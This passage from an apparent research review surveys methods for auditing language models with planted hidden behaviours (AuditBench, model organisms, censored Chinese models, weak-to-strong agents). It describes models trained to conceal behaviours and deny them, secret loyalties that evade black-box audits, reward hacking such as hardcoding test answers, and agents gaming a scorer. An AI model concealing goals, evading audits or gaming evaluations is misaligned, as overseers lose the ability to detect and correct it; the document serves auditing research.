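- To prevent confessions, they collected conversations in which a model playing the same role admitted to the behaviour, and rewrote its replies to remove the admissions. They then trained the target either to imitate the rewritten replies or, with a method called KTO, to prefer them to the original admissions.

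According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts before the second step, and models trained on conversations confessed in response to about 9%. In the first release, KTO reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

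| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one basic black-box technique | 34.5–35.0% |
| Continuing plain text, with scaffolding | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with scaffolding | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply, with scaffolding | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Scaffolding here means that another model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs the target on all of them and gives the agent the results. Without scaffolding, the same three techniques were no better than chat.

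White-box tools helped on some models and hurt on others. On models trained on documents without KTO, which were the easiest to audit, the five white-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made little difference on models trained on conversations without KTO, and lowered success by 3.5 and 3.8 points on the two groups trained with KTO. Across all 56 models, the tools did about as well on average as chat alone. This average is low largely because of honesty steering. The other four tools averaged about 3 points above chat.

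Activation oracles and a second form of steering were the best white-box tools, each beating chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. SAEs and the logit lens helped little overall, though SAEs sometimes made a large difference. For example, one model had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat, 8 with SAEs and 14 with activation oracles. Two of the scaffolded black-box tools did slightly better, with 15 each.

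No white-box tool helped the agent find the favouritism towards Anthropic's staff. When the agent used scaffolding to make the model write users' messages, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

Model organisms can also pick up behaviours that nobody meant to plant. In the first release of AuditBench, an average of 11.2% of the KTO training pairs contained a user's message where the model's reply should have been, so some models added invented user messages to their replies. An auditor could have reported this behaviour and received no credit for it. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Scaffolded black-box tools performed best both times.

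### Why useful evidence doesn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. They showed a tool's output to a language model that already knew the planted behaviour, and asked whether the output contained strong evidence of that behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test didn't help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

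Agents often underuse good tools. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent had a tool for making the model continue plain text, it never used the tool. With the basic version of this tool, the agent found some behaviours in only about 15% of runs, although the scaffolded version revealed them reliably. Scaffolding helps because the agent no longer has to think of dozens of different inputs and try them one at a time.

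A tool can also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. Agents that read Petri's summaries tested the model directly about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Petri helped with one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, which agents found in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But for concern about animal welfare, the number of successful runs fell from 60 to 37.

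The third explanation is that recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than working out what the behaviour is. One model wrote fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The SAE displayed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. These seem an obvious clue to anyone who already knows the behaviour, but the agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code.

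An advantage of black-box evidence is that it is often an example of the behaviour itself. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), black-box audits of models with planted biases succeeded more often when the models mentioned their bias more often (a correlation of 0.79). Black-box methods are therefore limited when a behaviour rarely appears. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that such audits missed a planted loyalty unless the auditor already knew whom the model favoured.

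### Was the comparison fair to interpretability?

AuditBench's models were trained to resist prompting but not to hide anything in their activations, which in that respect should have favoured white-box tools. In the LessWrong discussion of *AuditBench*, one reader was surprised that these tools didn't win and considered this a significant setback for their use in auditing. Another replied that the results count mainly against the current tools, because researchers have explored only a small part of the possible white-box methods.

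But the agent could direct the scaffolded black-box tools much more precisely than it could direct most of the white-box tools. It could hint at a situation to investigate, and the scaffolding would return new results for it. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools took no instructions and always returned readings from the same 50 general prompts. If a model behaves differently only towards Anthropic's staff, those prompts may not activate anything relevant. A fairer test would let the agent choose the prompts for both kinds of tool and give it the same amount of help with each.

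A better steering tool can also change how the methods rank. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a new honesty-steering tool that applies the vector differently and computes it from new data. On the two groups of AuditBench models trained on documents, its success rate was between 83% and 91%, compared with 35% to 39% for the original steering tool and 42% to 44% with no steering. The best scaffolded black-box tool had scored 83% and 87% on the same groups. The new tool moved steering from worse than chat to about level with the best black-box method, though only on the models that were easier to audit.

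A white-box tool can also get credit for information that a good prompt would have revealed. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed the *Pando* benchmark to separate what a tool adds from what prompting reveals. They trained 720 small models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule about ten pieces of information, such as saying yes only if a risk estimate is above 70 and logging is off. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation, and a third had no training in explaining. Every auditor saw the same ten answers from a model, plus the output of at most one tool, then predicted the model's other answers.

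When the models' explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When the explanations were false or missing, tools that use gradients to estimate how much each piece of information affects the answer improved accuracy by 3 to 5 points. SAEs and the logit lens didn't reliably help even then, apparently because they mostly showed what information was in the prompt rather than which parts decided the answer.

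### What does an audit score measure?

A success rate on AuditBench depends on the agent's skill and the number of guesses allowed, as well as the quality of the tool. An agent that always included flattery and deference to users among its ten guesses would identify 2 of the 14 behaviours (14%) without examining any model. Wrong guesses don't lower the score, and every model has a planted behaviour, so the score doesn't penalise false alarms like those in the sandbagging game.

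The score is also meaningful only if the model really has the behaviour. If the model barely exhibits it, an auditor may fail for reasons unrelated to the tool. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used smaller AuditBench models based on Qwen3 14B. The researchers first checked how clearly each one exhibited its behaviour compared with the original Qwen model, and kept seven.

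Changing the definition of success can change which tool looks best. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, the natural language autoencoder helped agents find the root cause of the model's behaviour but didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases they found.

An auditor also doesn't know what to ask, unlike the engineer with a million lines of code. A tool could succeed in an audit by revealing that a model's computation involves AI regulation, without showing whether the model's statements about regulation are true. It could therefore score well on audits and have a PGR of zero on the engineer's question, while a method with a high PGR might never reveal a hidden loyalty.

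*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested interpretability on behaviours that nobody had planted. An automated pipeline looked for unexpected behaviour in a model's replies, such as a coding mistake, then edited the prompt and sampled new replies to see whether the behaviour changed. Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict the result of each edit from the original transcript. It did no better when it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE, although all three had helped in earlier audits of models with planted behaviours.

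The tools usually identified both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but these were normally visible in the transcript anyway. The tools almost never showed whether that part of the prompt caused the behaviour. Most of the behaviours were also simpler than those that worry auditors. Karvonen and colleagues think that more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader, might be easier to read from activations. Until there is evidence of that, they recommend treating the tools' output as only suggestive evidence of what caused a behaviour, and checking it by experiment where possible.

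## Does the way a behaviour was planted decide which method wins?

White-box tools have helped in several audits of models with planted behaviours, but not with the behaviours that nobody had planted. Planting may make a behaviour easier to detect in the model's internals. To give a model a false belief about baking, researchers might train it on tens of thousands of documents, all about cakes. A commercial model's training data covers almost every subject, and an unwanted behaviour may come from a tiny part of it. If concentrated training leaves a detectable trace in the activations, a white-box tool can score well by finding that trace, and might find much less in a commercial model. Prompting would benefit only if the trace also showed in the model's replies.

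### Traces on unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) looked for such marks in 33 model organisms based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty of the organisms had been trained on invented documents that stated false facts, six on harmful advice, and one on sequences of numbers that gave it a preference for cats. The other six had been trained to keep a word secret.

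The method compares each organism with the model it came from:

1. Run both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary text and record the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the organism's, and average the differences over all the passages.
3. Translate this average difference into words, with the logit lens or a similar tool called Patchscope.
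4. Add a multiple of the difference to the organism's activations while it answers 20 everyday requests, and read the replies.

Between 20% and 80% of Patchscope's top words were related to the training topic, even though few of the passages had anything to do with the planted behaviour. A model that had only learned to answer certain questions differently should not have produced this result. When the researchers asked the organism with false beliefs about baking for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and steered it in this way, it began to describe a cake-baking method. Patchscope's top words for the cat-loving organism included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", though that organism's training data contained only numbers.

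An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each organism was trained on. It identified at least the broad topic for 91% of the organisms with these readings and five prompts, but for only 39% with 50 prompts and no readings. It got most of the details right for 30% of the organisms with the readings and 1% without them.

Minder and colleagues think the marks are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents better by representing cakes no matter what it is reading. To test this, they replaced the part of the organism's activations that carried the mark with the original model's values. This made the organisms worse at predicting their training documents, and two of the three models they tested became better at predicting unrelated text.

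Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace of this kind. The marks were still readable when the researchers compared an organism with the model from before its chat training, so a small amount of narrow training had overshadowed all the changes from chat training. This is good evidence that the marks come from how researchers build organisms, and that tools which rely on them would do worse on most real models.

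Mixing 4,000 ordinary, unrelated passages into 40,000 invented documents significantly weakened the marks, and with 40,000 passages the agents' average grade never rose above 2 out of 5. But the false facts were also less firmly implanted, especially in Llama 3.2 1B, where the marks disappeared fastest. A diluted organism may therefore be harder to audit partly because the planted behaviour is weaker.

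### The same behaviour planted in seven ways

*The Model Organism Lottery* describes experiments that separate these two explanations. The researchers planted three harmless behaviours: eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines when discussing military subjects. They used seven training methods and two models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters.

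Six of the methods trained a finished model further on one of three kinds of data, either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. The three kinds were conversations that showed the behaviour, invented documents, and pairs of replies in which the preferred reply showed the behaviour. Training on such pairs is called direct preference optimization (DPO).

The seventh method, integrated DPO, is meant to be more like natural training. OLMo's developers published their data, so the researchers could repeat the model's original preference training, changing or adding some preference pairs to plant the behaviour. These made up less than 2.5% of the about 378,000 pairs. For Gemma, whose data isn't public, the researchers added a similar stage of training.

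Combining seven methods, three behaviours and two base models gives 42 organisms. Another 19 repeat the cake organisms with reordered data or the submarine organisms with newly generated data, for a total of 61.

For each behaviour, the researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until all the versions showed it about equally often on relevant prompts. With OLMo, the cake facts took 13,504 examples with mixed DPO, but only 960 with documents alone. On 435 new prompts, nearly all the organisms came within 6 percentage points of the integrated version. The rates were roughly 30% for the cake facts, 12% for Italian food and 75% for submarines. The researchers also checked that the behaviours rarely appeared in answers to unrelated prompts, and that a language model could learn little about them from ordinary replies. The submarine organisms trained on documents failed this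 last check, so the main results exclude them.

They then used activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens to compare the organism's activations with those of a model without the behaviour. The Jacobian lens is a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes in how a model represents words from one layer to the next. The table shows the logit lens results for OLMo and submarines, scored by the share of the lens's predicted probability that went to words related to the behaviour.

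| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Relevant replies that mention submarines | Score at the last layer | Score one layer earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| Later DPO, mixed with unrelated data | 77.5% | 9.5% | 7.3% |
| Later DPO alone | 74.9% | 20.8% | 10.1% |
| Conversations, mixed with unrelated data | 76.6% | 16.2% | 0.8% |
| Conversations alone | 75.2% | 68.7% | 0.3% |

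At the last layer, the highest score is twenty times the lowest, although the organism with the lowest score mentions submarines slightly more often than the one with the highest. One layer earlier, the organism that scored highest at the last layer scores lowest. An auditor who tried the lens on only one of these organisms, or at only one layer, could have reached almost any conclusion about the lens.

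With activation oracles and steering, the integrated version was the hardest or second hardest to interpret for essentially every behaviour on both base models. Activation oracles led to the right answer 11% of the time on integrated organisms, against 41% for the trained organisms in general. The logit lens seemed to work best on the integrated version for Italian food, but this may be noise, because the high score came from a layer where the scores for that behaviour didn't exceed the noise level. The other training methods ranked differently depending on the behaviour, the tool and the base model. The order of the training data made little difference.

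The researchers also made 96 further organisms by distillation. They trained a clean OLMo model on replies from a Gemma organism, or the reverse, until it showed the behaviour about as often as its teacher. Activation oracles succeeded on 16% of attempts with the students of trained organisms, and on only 6% when the teacher had learned by DPO. A student may be harder to interpret because it is trained on a model's ordinary replies rather than the oddly written data used to train its teacher. Distillation takes much less compute than repeating a model's original preference training, so it could make harder organisms widely available.

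Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo, it made the behaviour much harder to identify twice, much easier twice, and made little difference four times. Some of the benefit that Minder and colleagues saw from mixing may therefore have come from weaker behaviour. Weaker behaviour can't explain all of the benefit, because two of their three models lost most of the marks while keeping most of the false belief. The mixed-in data also differed. About 36% of the chat data in *Lottery* was duplicated, which may have made it a poor imitation of broad training.

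### Does the order of the tools change?

These results show that the planting method affects how well a tool works, but they don't show which tool is best. Oracles are scored by their rate of correct identifications, steering by a grade from 1 to 5, and the two lenses by a probability, so *The Model Organism Lottery* ranks training methods within each tool but doesn't rank the tools. It also can't compare the tools with prompting, because the researchers wanted organisms whose ordinary replies revealed as little as possible. But the training methods ranked differently from one tool to another, so the tools' relative strengths must have varied between organisms.

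SAEs were one of the four main tools in an earlier version of the work, but they appear only in an appendix of the current version because they produced so little signal. On prompts unrelated to the behaviour, just 1 of 12 organisms scored above the noise level, and only slightly.

AuditBench offers more direct evidence that the ranking of methods can change. White-box tools beat chat alone on models that had learned from documents without KTO, but did worse than chat alone on both groups trained with KTO. However, AuditBench didn't match the strength of the behaviours across versions, so the ranking may have changed because some versions showed their behaviour more often. Combining the strength matching of the *Lottery* experiments with AuditBench's comparison of white-box and black-box tools would answer the question, but nobody seems to have done this.

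### Keeping the rest of the model intact

Narrow training can also damage a model, and the damage can make a tool look worse than it is. *How to train your model organism* (October 2026) argues that an organism should keep the original model's abilities and style as well as having the planted behaviour. It recommends three things:

- Use DPO instead of training on example replies.
- Don't mix in chat data without a specific reason.
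- After training, move the model part of the way back towards the original by averaging their weights: W = (1 − q) × W(original) + q × W(trained). With a q of 0.8, the model keeps 80% of the change from training.

The main evidence comes from versions of Llama 3.1 8B with biases in medical questions, such as a tendency to diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis. Organisms trained with DPO scored 10 to 17 points higher on medical accuracy than those trained on example answers, on a scale where the original model scores 100. Chat data made an organism's reasoning easier to tell from the original model's in all six comparisons, partly because the organism picked up the formatting of the chats. The researchers plot averaging results for only one organism. Its bias stayed just as common down to a q of 0.8, while the model's abilities recovered, but the bias became too rare at 0.6 and below.

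The advice about chat data conflicts with Minder and colleagues' recommendation to mix in as much unrelated data as possible. But the medical organisms had almost no readable marks to begin with, so mixing couldn't help them. It is probably best to check an organism for marks first, and to add unrelated data only if it has some.

Less damaged organisms were easier to read with the logit lens. Among 19 organisms from the *Lottery* experiments, the lens's score correlated with general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, at 0.76. The researchers also retrained 80 organisms from the *Pando* benchmark with DPO, and the lens improved most on those whose general abilities had recovered most. These are correlations, so something else about the training might explain both the lens's results and the organisms' general abilities.

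Damage can also make prompting less effective. Some of the original *Pando* organisms were trained only on one-word answers, and in one example the organism gave no explanation when asked for one. A white-box tool would have an unfair advantage over prompting on such a model, since most commercial models will at least offer an explanation.

Realism affected the results in different directions for different biases. The Jacobian lens revealed more in organisms biased by a patient's race when they had kept more of their medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). It revealed less in those biased by gender when they had kept more of their chat ability (−0.40). In audits of 163 medical organisms, all three white-box tools helped find the racial bias, while steering made auditors slightly worse at finding the age bias. The base model was the same throughout, so the choice of behaviour alone can change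 whether a tool helps.

### Models trained to withhold political facts

A more natural testbed uses behaviours that the experimenters did not create. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used Chinese models that refuse to discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or make false claims about them. The models sometimes answer the same questions correctly, so they must contain at least some of the knowledge they usually withhold.

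The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3 32B answered least accurately. They used 10 to develop their methods and 90 for the test. To get the correct answers, they asked GPT-4.1 mini each question 20 times, split its replies into separate facts, and kept those that appeared at least three times and that a third model confirmed. This gave them more than 1,500 facts to look for in a model's replies.

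They compared the following ways of getting two Qwen3 models to tell the truth:

- a system prompt that asks for honesty
- writing the start of the model's reply or of the user's next message
- continuing a plain text, outside the usual chat format, in which a censored AI and an unbiased AI answer the same question
- filling the prompt with 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions
- further training on honest replies about unrelated subjects
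- steering towards honesty
- removing the direction in the model's activations that is linked to refusals

Almost all of these methods improved on ordinary questioning. The most reliable were the plain text, the truthful examples and the honesty training. Over ten replies, the smaller model mentioned 26% of the facts with ordinary questions and 73% after honesty training. The plain text and the truthful examples also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but no method eliminated false answers.

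Having the models write the user's message made them less honest, although it was one of the best techniques in AuditBench. Qwen3 32B usually finished the user's message and then wrote a censored reply to it, while the smaller model tended to stop after a few words. A black-box method that works on planted behaviours can therefore also fail elsewhere.

Casademunt and colleagues also tested methods for detecting false replies. The simplest was to show a model its own reply, presented as another model's, and ask whether it was accurate. This worked nearly as well as asking the uncensored GPT-4.1 mini. Linear probes did about as well on the smaller model and worse on the larger one, but took much less compute to run. The researchers had trained the probes on pairs of identical statements about unrelated subjects, one following an instruction to be accurate and the other an instruction to give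 false information. An SAE gave no useful evidence about the censored facts. Prompting did at least as well as the tools that read activations, as it had on most of the planted behaviours.

This testbed avoids the traces left by an experimenter's narrow training, but what its models know is less certain. If a method gets Qwen to state a fact, Qwen probably knew it, because none of the training or prompts contained information about the sensitive topics. If the method fails, Qwen may be hiding the fact or may never have learned it. The list of facts can't show which, because it comes from another company's model.

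The choice of questions also affects the ranking. The researchers preferred questions that Qwen sometimes answered truthfully and sometimes didn't. They expect that removing the refusal direction would easily have won on questions that Qwen always refused. The censorship may also be fairly shallow, since even unrelated chat examples in the prompt weakened it. Eliciting the truth might be harder from a model with a stronger incentive to hide it.

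### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Karvonen and colleagues scored explanations on the predictions they support, which avoids the question of what a model knows. In one of their examples, Gemma 3 27B had to describe a function called randomNum, with two inputs named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range of outputs in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30, so the names had evidently misled it. An explanation that mentions the names should help someone predict this result.

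Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, the researchers counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims were also plausible, because they came from edits that the investigating agent had selected as worth trying.

As the previous section described, activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and SAEs did not help Claude Opus 4.8 predict the results. With various limits on how much the predictor could use the tools, the largest improvement in AUROC was 0.004, on 1,294 claims about Gemma. Two predictors from other companies did no better. The tools' readings sometimes changed the predictor's answer, but they misled it about as much as they helped.

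Karvonen and colleagues offer an explanation that fits the evidence from narrow training. A planted behaviour often shows up as a concept that doesn't belong. If a model is hiding the word "gold", for example, a tool may detect the idea of gold in a conversation that never mentions it, and an auditor only has to notice the mismatch. In randomNum, the names "max" and "min" are part of the prompt, so detecting them adds nothing. The auditor needs to know that the names caused the mistake, but the autoencoder's descriptions stated a cause outright for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit mattered.

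The test is realistic because the behaviours are varied and most of them occurred in replies to real users' prompts. The labels are reliable because the researchers measured how each edit changed the model's replies, but they have no independent record of what happened inside the model. Anyone who can edit the prompt can also get the answer without a white-box tool. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, and see the test as a stand-in for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

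The test may also be unfair to some tools. The predictor could only read activations, because changing them would come close to running the experiment, so the test couldn't measure the value of steering. And since some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit, nobody knows how much better the predictions could have been.

### A convenient substitute

Using a weak model in place of a human supervisor raises a similar problem. A small language model is easy to obtain and makes mistakes at a known rate, but its mistakes may be harder for a strong model to copy than a person's. A model organism is easy to make and has a known behaviour, but that behaviour may be easier to read from activations than one that developed naturally. Both substitutes may make the task look easier than it is. Weak supervisors also give an advantage to training on weak labels, and model organisms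 give one to white-box tools.

Students trained on sets of labels with the same error rate still differed greatly, depending on which examples were mislabelled. The same tool also scored very differently on model organisms that showed a behaviour equally often.

For supervisors, researchers could settle the matter by paying people to label the same examples. The closest equivalent for planted behaviours would be to copy a natural one. Researchers could train an uncensored model, in several ways, to withhold the facts that Qwen withholds, and run the same methods on Qwen and the copies. If the methods ranked in the same order on Qwen and on one of the copies, that would be a good reason to use that copy's training recipe for other behaviours.

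Even then, the natural behaviours available are a biased sample, because someone has to notice a behaviour before anyone can build a testbed around it. People knew about Chinese censorship from the models' replies, and the agent that selected behaviours for Karvonen and colleagues also worked from replies. These testbeds may therefore favour black-box methods, much as narrow training can favour white-box ones. Neither kind of testbed includes natural behaviours that leave no sign in a model's ordinary replies, for which white-box tools would be most valuable.

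## What happens when several kinds of method run on one testbed?

Researchers usually compare similar methods, such as one probe with another, or debate with consultancy. Few have run methods from different families on the same task and scored them with the same metric. The broadest attempt is *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), in which Wen and colleagues tested five existing methods and then had AI agents look for better ones.

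### Five existing methods and nine agents

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, which has half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion. The models had to decide which of two chatbot replies people prefer, whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct, and whether a program solves a coding problem. Each task had one test set similar to the training data and another that was harder or came from a different source.

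The five existing methods were training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, unsupervised elicitation, prompting without examples, and critic training, which uses reinforcement learning. For prompting, the researchers used a prompt that Anthropic had optimised for its pretrained models. Two of them spent seven days tuning the other four methods. Their best performance gap recovered (PGR) on the chat task was 0.23. Most of the baselines scored around 0.2, so the families of methods performed about equally before the agents started.

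The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that shared their findings and code. Each began with a different vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, they reached a PGR of 0.97 on the chat task for about $18,000. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without separate starting points soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human-tuned score.

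The researchers describe five of the agents' methods in detail:

| Method | What it uses besides the weak labels | PGR on chat |
|---|---|---|
| Probe plus consistency training | Activations, and the student's answers with the replies in both orders | 0.93 |
| Estimating when the supervisor is wrong | The student's answers to several prompts | 0.78 |
| Keeping labels that fit the student's representations | Activations | 0.75 |
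| Confident labels first, then all labels | Nothing | 0.68 |
| Softening labels that the student finds hard to learn | The student's predictions and training losses | 0.62 |

The fourth method simply trains on the half of the labels that the supervisor is most confident about, then continues on the full set at half the learning rate. One of the human-tuned baselines also trained on confident labels, yet no baseline exceeded 0.23. Small changes to a recipe, or a much longer search for good settings, can apparently matter more than which family of methods is used.

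### The method that scored 0.93

This method combines a probe, weak labels and a consistency check:

1. Train a contrast-consistent search (CCS) probe on each layer of the student, without labels, and keep the one with the lowest loss.
2. Take the end of the probe's scale that agrees with most of the weak labels to mean "better".
3. Give each training example a weight. If the probe and the weak label agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, it is a small fraction of the lower one.
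4. Fine-tune the student for one pass, picking examples with high weights more often and showing each pair of replies in both orders.
5. Try small random changes to the student's weights, and move towards those that make its answers more consistent and more confident.
6. Do all of this with 16 random seeds and average the predictions, leaving out the most extreme ones.

Step 5 needs no labels either. Let p be the probability the student gives to the first reply being better, and q the probability it gives to the reply in first place after the two have swapped positions. The score is

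(1 − |p − (1 − q)|) × |2p − 1|

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, the score is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. A student that always answers 0.5 is perfectly consistent but scores 0, because the second factor measures confidence. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. A student that always prefers the longer reply would also be consistent, so the method still relies on the weak labels to learn the right concept.

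A short calculation shows why step 3 might help. Suppose the weak label is right on 70% of examples and the probe on 75%, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree on 60% of examples (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25), and on those they are right 87.5% of the time, so the student trains mainly on labels that are much more accurate than either source alone. But if both sources tend to make the same mistakes, agreement is much weaker evidence that a label is right, and the method will favour the examples on which both are wrong. This could easily happen with human supervisors, since a probe may pick up human opinion instead of truth.

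This method combines a probe that needs access to activations, labels from a weak supervisor, and an unsupervised consistency check, so it makes little sense to credit its result to one family. It would be more useful to remove one component at a time and measure how far PGR falls. The method scored 0.93, and the one that needs no activations scored 0.68, but that difference is not an estimate of the probe's value because the better method also has the consistency training and the 16 seeds.

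### Debate as a source of better labels

Oversight can also be part of a hybrid method. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) had a strong model debate each example and trained a small model on correct labels with the debate as extra context. They then trained the strong model on new data labelled by the small model. This improved results on the language tasks from OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments. They also report that debate beat the other oversight techniques they tried, and that a group of weak models did better when its members saw differently sampled debates. In an earlier version of the idea, *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), two other models argue for and against each answer to a science question. The weak model reads their final explanations and labels the answer, without special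 training on debates.

Debate changes the supervisor in these experiments, so PGR depends on whether the floor is the supervisor's accuracy with or without debate. Suppose a supervisor is 60% accurate alone and 68% accurate with debate, the student reaches 74%, and the ceiling is 80%. PGR is 0.7 if the floor is the unaided supervisor and 0.5 if it is the aided one. Debate contributed 8 of the 14 points gained, and weak-to-strong training contributed the other 6. Reporting both floors lets readers see how much each part of the hybrid contributes.

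Combining methods doesn't always make them reliable, as Canavan and colleagues found with their hybrids of unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods.

### Does the result hold on other data?

Wen and colleagues took two of the agents' methods from the chat task and applied them to mathematics and coding. They could retune the settings but not change the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human-tuned score. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened the results on coding. It relied heavily on the student's answers from before training, which were much weaker for code.

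They also tried one of the methods, which estimates when the supervisor is wrong, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. When the model had to choose between replies by giving a single letter, its preferences were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect they elicited those preferences badly, since they didn't let the model reason first. One failed attempt doesn't prove the method can't work on large models, but there is no evidence yet that it does.

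A third problem came from the datasets. The agents noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct. On coding, they could group the solutions by the model that wrote them, and some groups contained more correct solutions than others. A method that exploits these patterns can get a high PGR without using the weak supervisor or anything the student knows. Researchers often look for such shortcuts by testing on data from a different source, but these shortcuts worked there too, presumably because that data had the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore used only the chat task for the search.

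A possible control is to run a successful method with the weak model as the student. If accuracy were just as high, the method wouldn't be drawing on the strong model's knowledge.

Another reason the chat score of 0.97 is probably too high is that the agents had unlimited access to the scorer. This turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose between versions of a method. If 100 versions are equally good and each measured PGR has an independent standard error of 0.05, the highest-scoring one will look more than 0.1 better than it is. Some agents also gamed the scoring in ways the researchers had not predicted, and the researchers disqualified the entries they caught. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten for hundreds of hours of work. The results on mathematics and coding are better evidence than the 0.97, because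 the agents had developed the methods on a different task.

### Did each method have an equal chance?

The figures of 0.23 and 0.97 differ in effort as well as in method. The first came from two people working for seven days on four methods, and the second from 800 hours of work by agents. A comparison between families of methods would give each family the same number of agent-hours and limit one group of agents to weak labels, another to prompts and another to critics. Giving the agents separate starting points was a step towards this, but they read each other's findings and could go in any direction.

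Compute also affects the comparison. The 0.93 method trains 16 students and then adjusts each one with a random search. Averaging over many seeds and both orders of the replies would probably improve plain fine-tuning too. Unless the baselines get the same treatment, some of the improvement attributed to the probe may come from the averaging.

The small size of the models probably put critic training at a disadvantage. Wen and colleagues report that ideas involving reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt mostly failed on models this small, and think they might work on more capable ones. Critic training needs both reinforcement learning and a teacher that can use a critique. A model with half a billion parameters is far smaller than the judges in most debate experiments, and even Gemma 7B gained nothing from debate. The critic's low score is therefore weak evidence about oversight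 in general.

The only interpretability methods tested were probes and other uses of activations to select or correct labels. None of the baselines was an auditing tool, such as a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle, and these models had no hidden behaviour for such a tool to find. The testbed can't show whether a developer should spend the next month on audits or on better training.

Methods can also differ in how many labels they need. In weak-to-strong experiments, the student usually gets no correct labels at all, but a real developer could often pay experts for a few. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, gave every method the same budget instead. A correct label cost one imaginary dollar and a weak label ten cents. The table shows average accuracy with the best mix of labels for each method and budget:

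| Method | $17 | $65 | $257 | $1,025 | $4,097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no training | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then correct ones | 60% | 70% | 77% | 82% | 87% |
| The same, with two examples in each prompt | 63% | 75% | 77% | 84% | 88% |
| The same as the second row, but buying correct labels where the model is least certain | 60% | 70% | 79% | 82% | 87% |

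With $65 or less, it was best to buy only weak labels, and with $4,097, only correct ones. At $257, the best mix was about 90% weak labels, such as 1,215 weak and 135 correct. Prompting alone was the only one of these methods that worked on a $5 budget, where it also reached 58%. So a researcher could make prompting or either kind of fine-tuning look best by choosing the budget.

Larger models needed fewer labels. In a test on exam questions, 256 correct labels elicited most of what a 70-billion-parameter Llama model knew, but did not reliably elicit what the 8-billion-parameter one knew. So where weak labels are the better use of a budget on a small model, a few correct labels may be better on a large one. Mallen and Belrose expect prompting to do worse on tasks unlike the pretraining data.

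When experts disagree or make mistakes, researchers also have to decide how to use the limited number of labels set aside for scoring. *Don't Label Twice* (2024) proves that the best way to find the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers is to collect one label for each of many examples, instead of several labels for each of a few.

### A shared test of ten alignment failures

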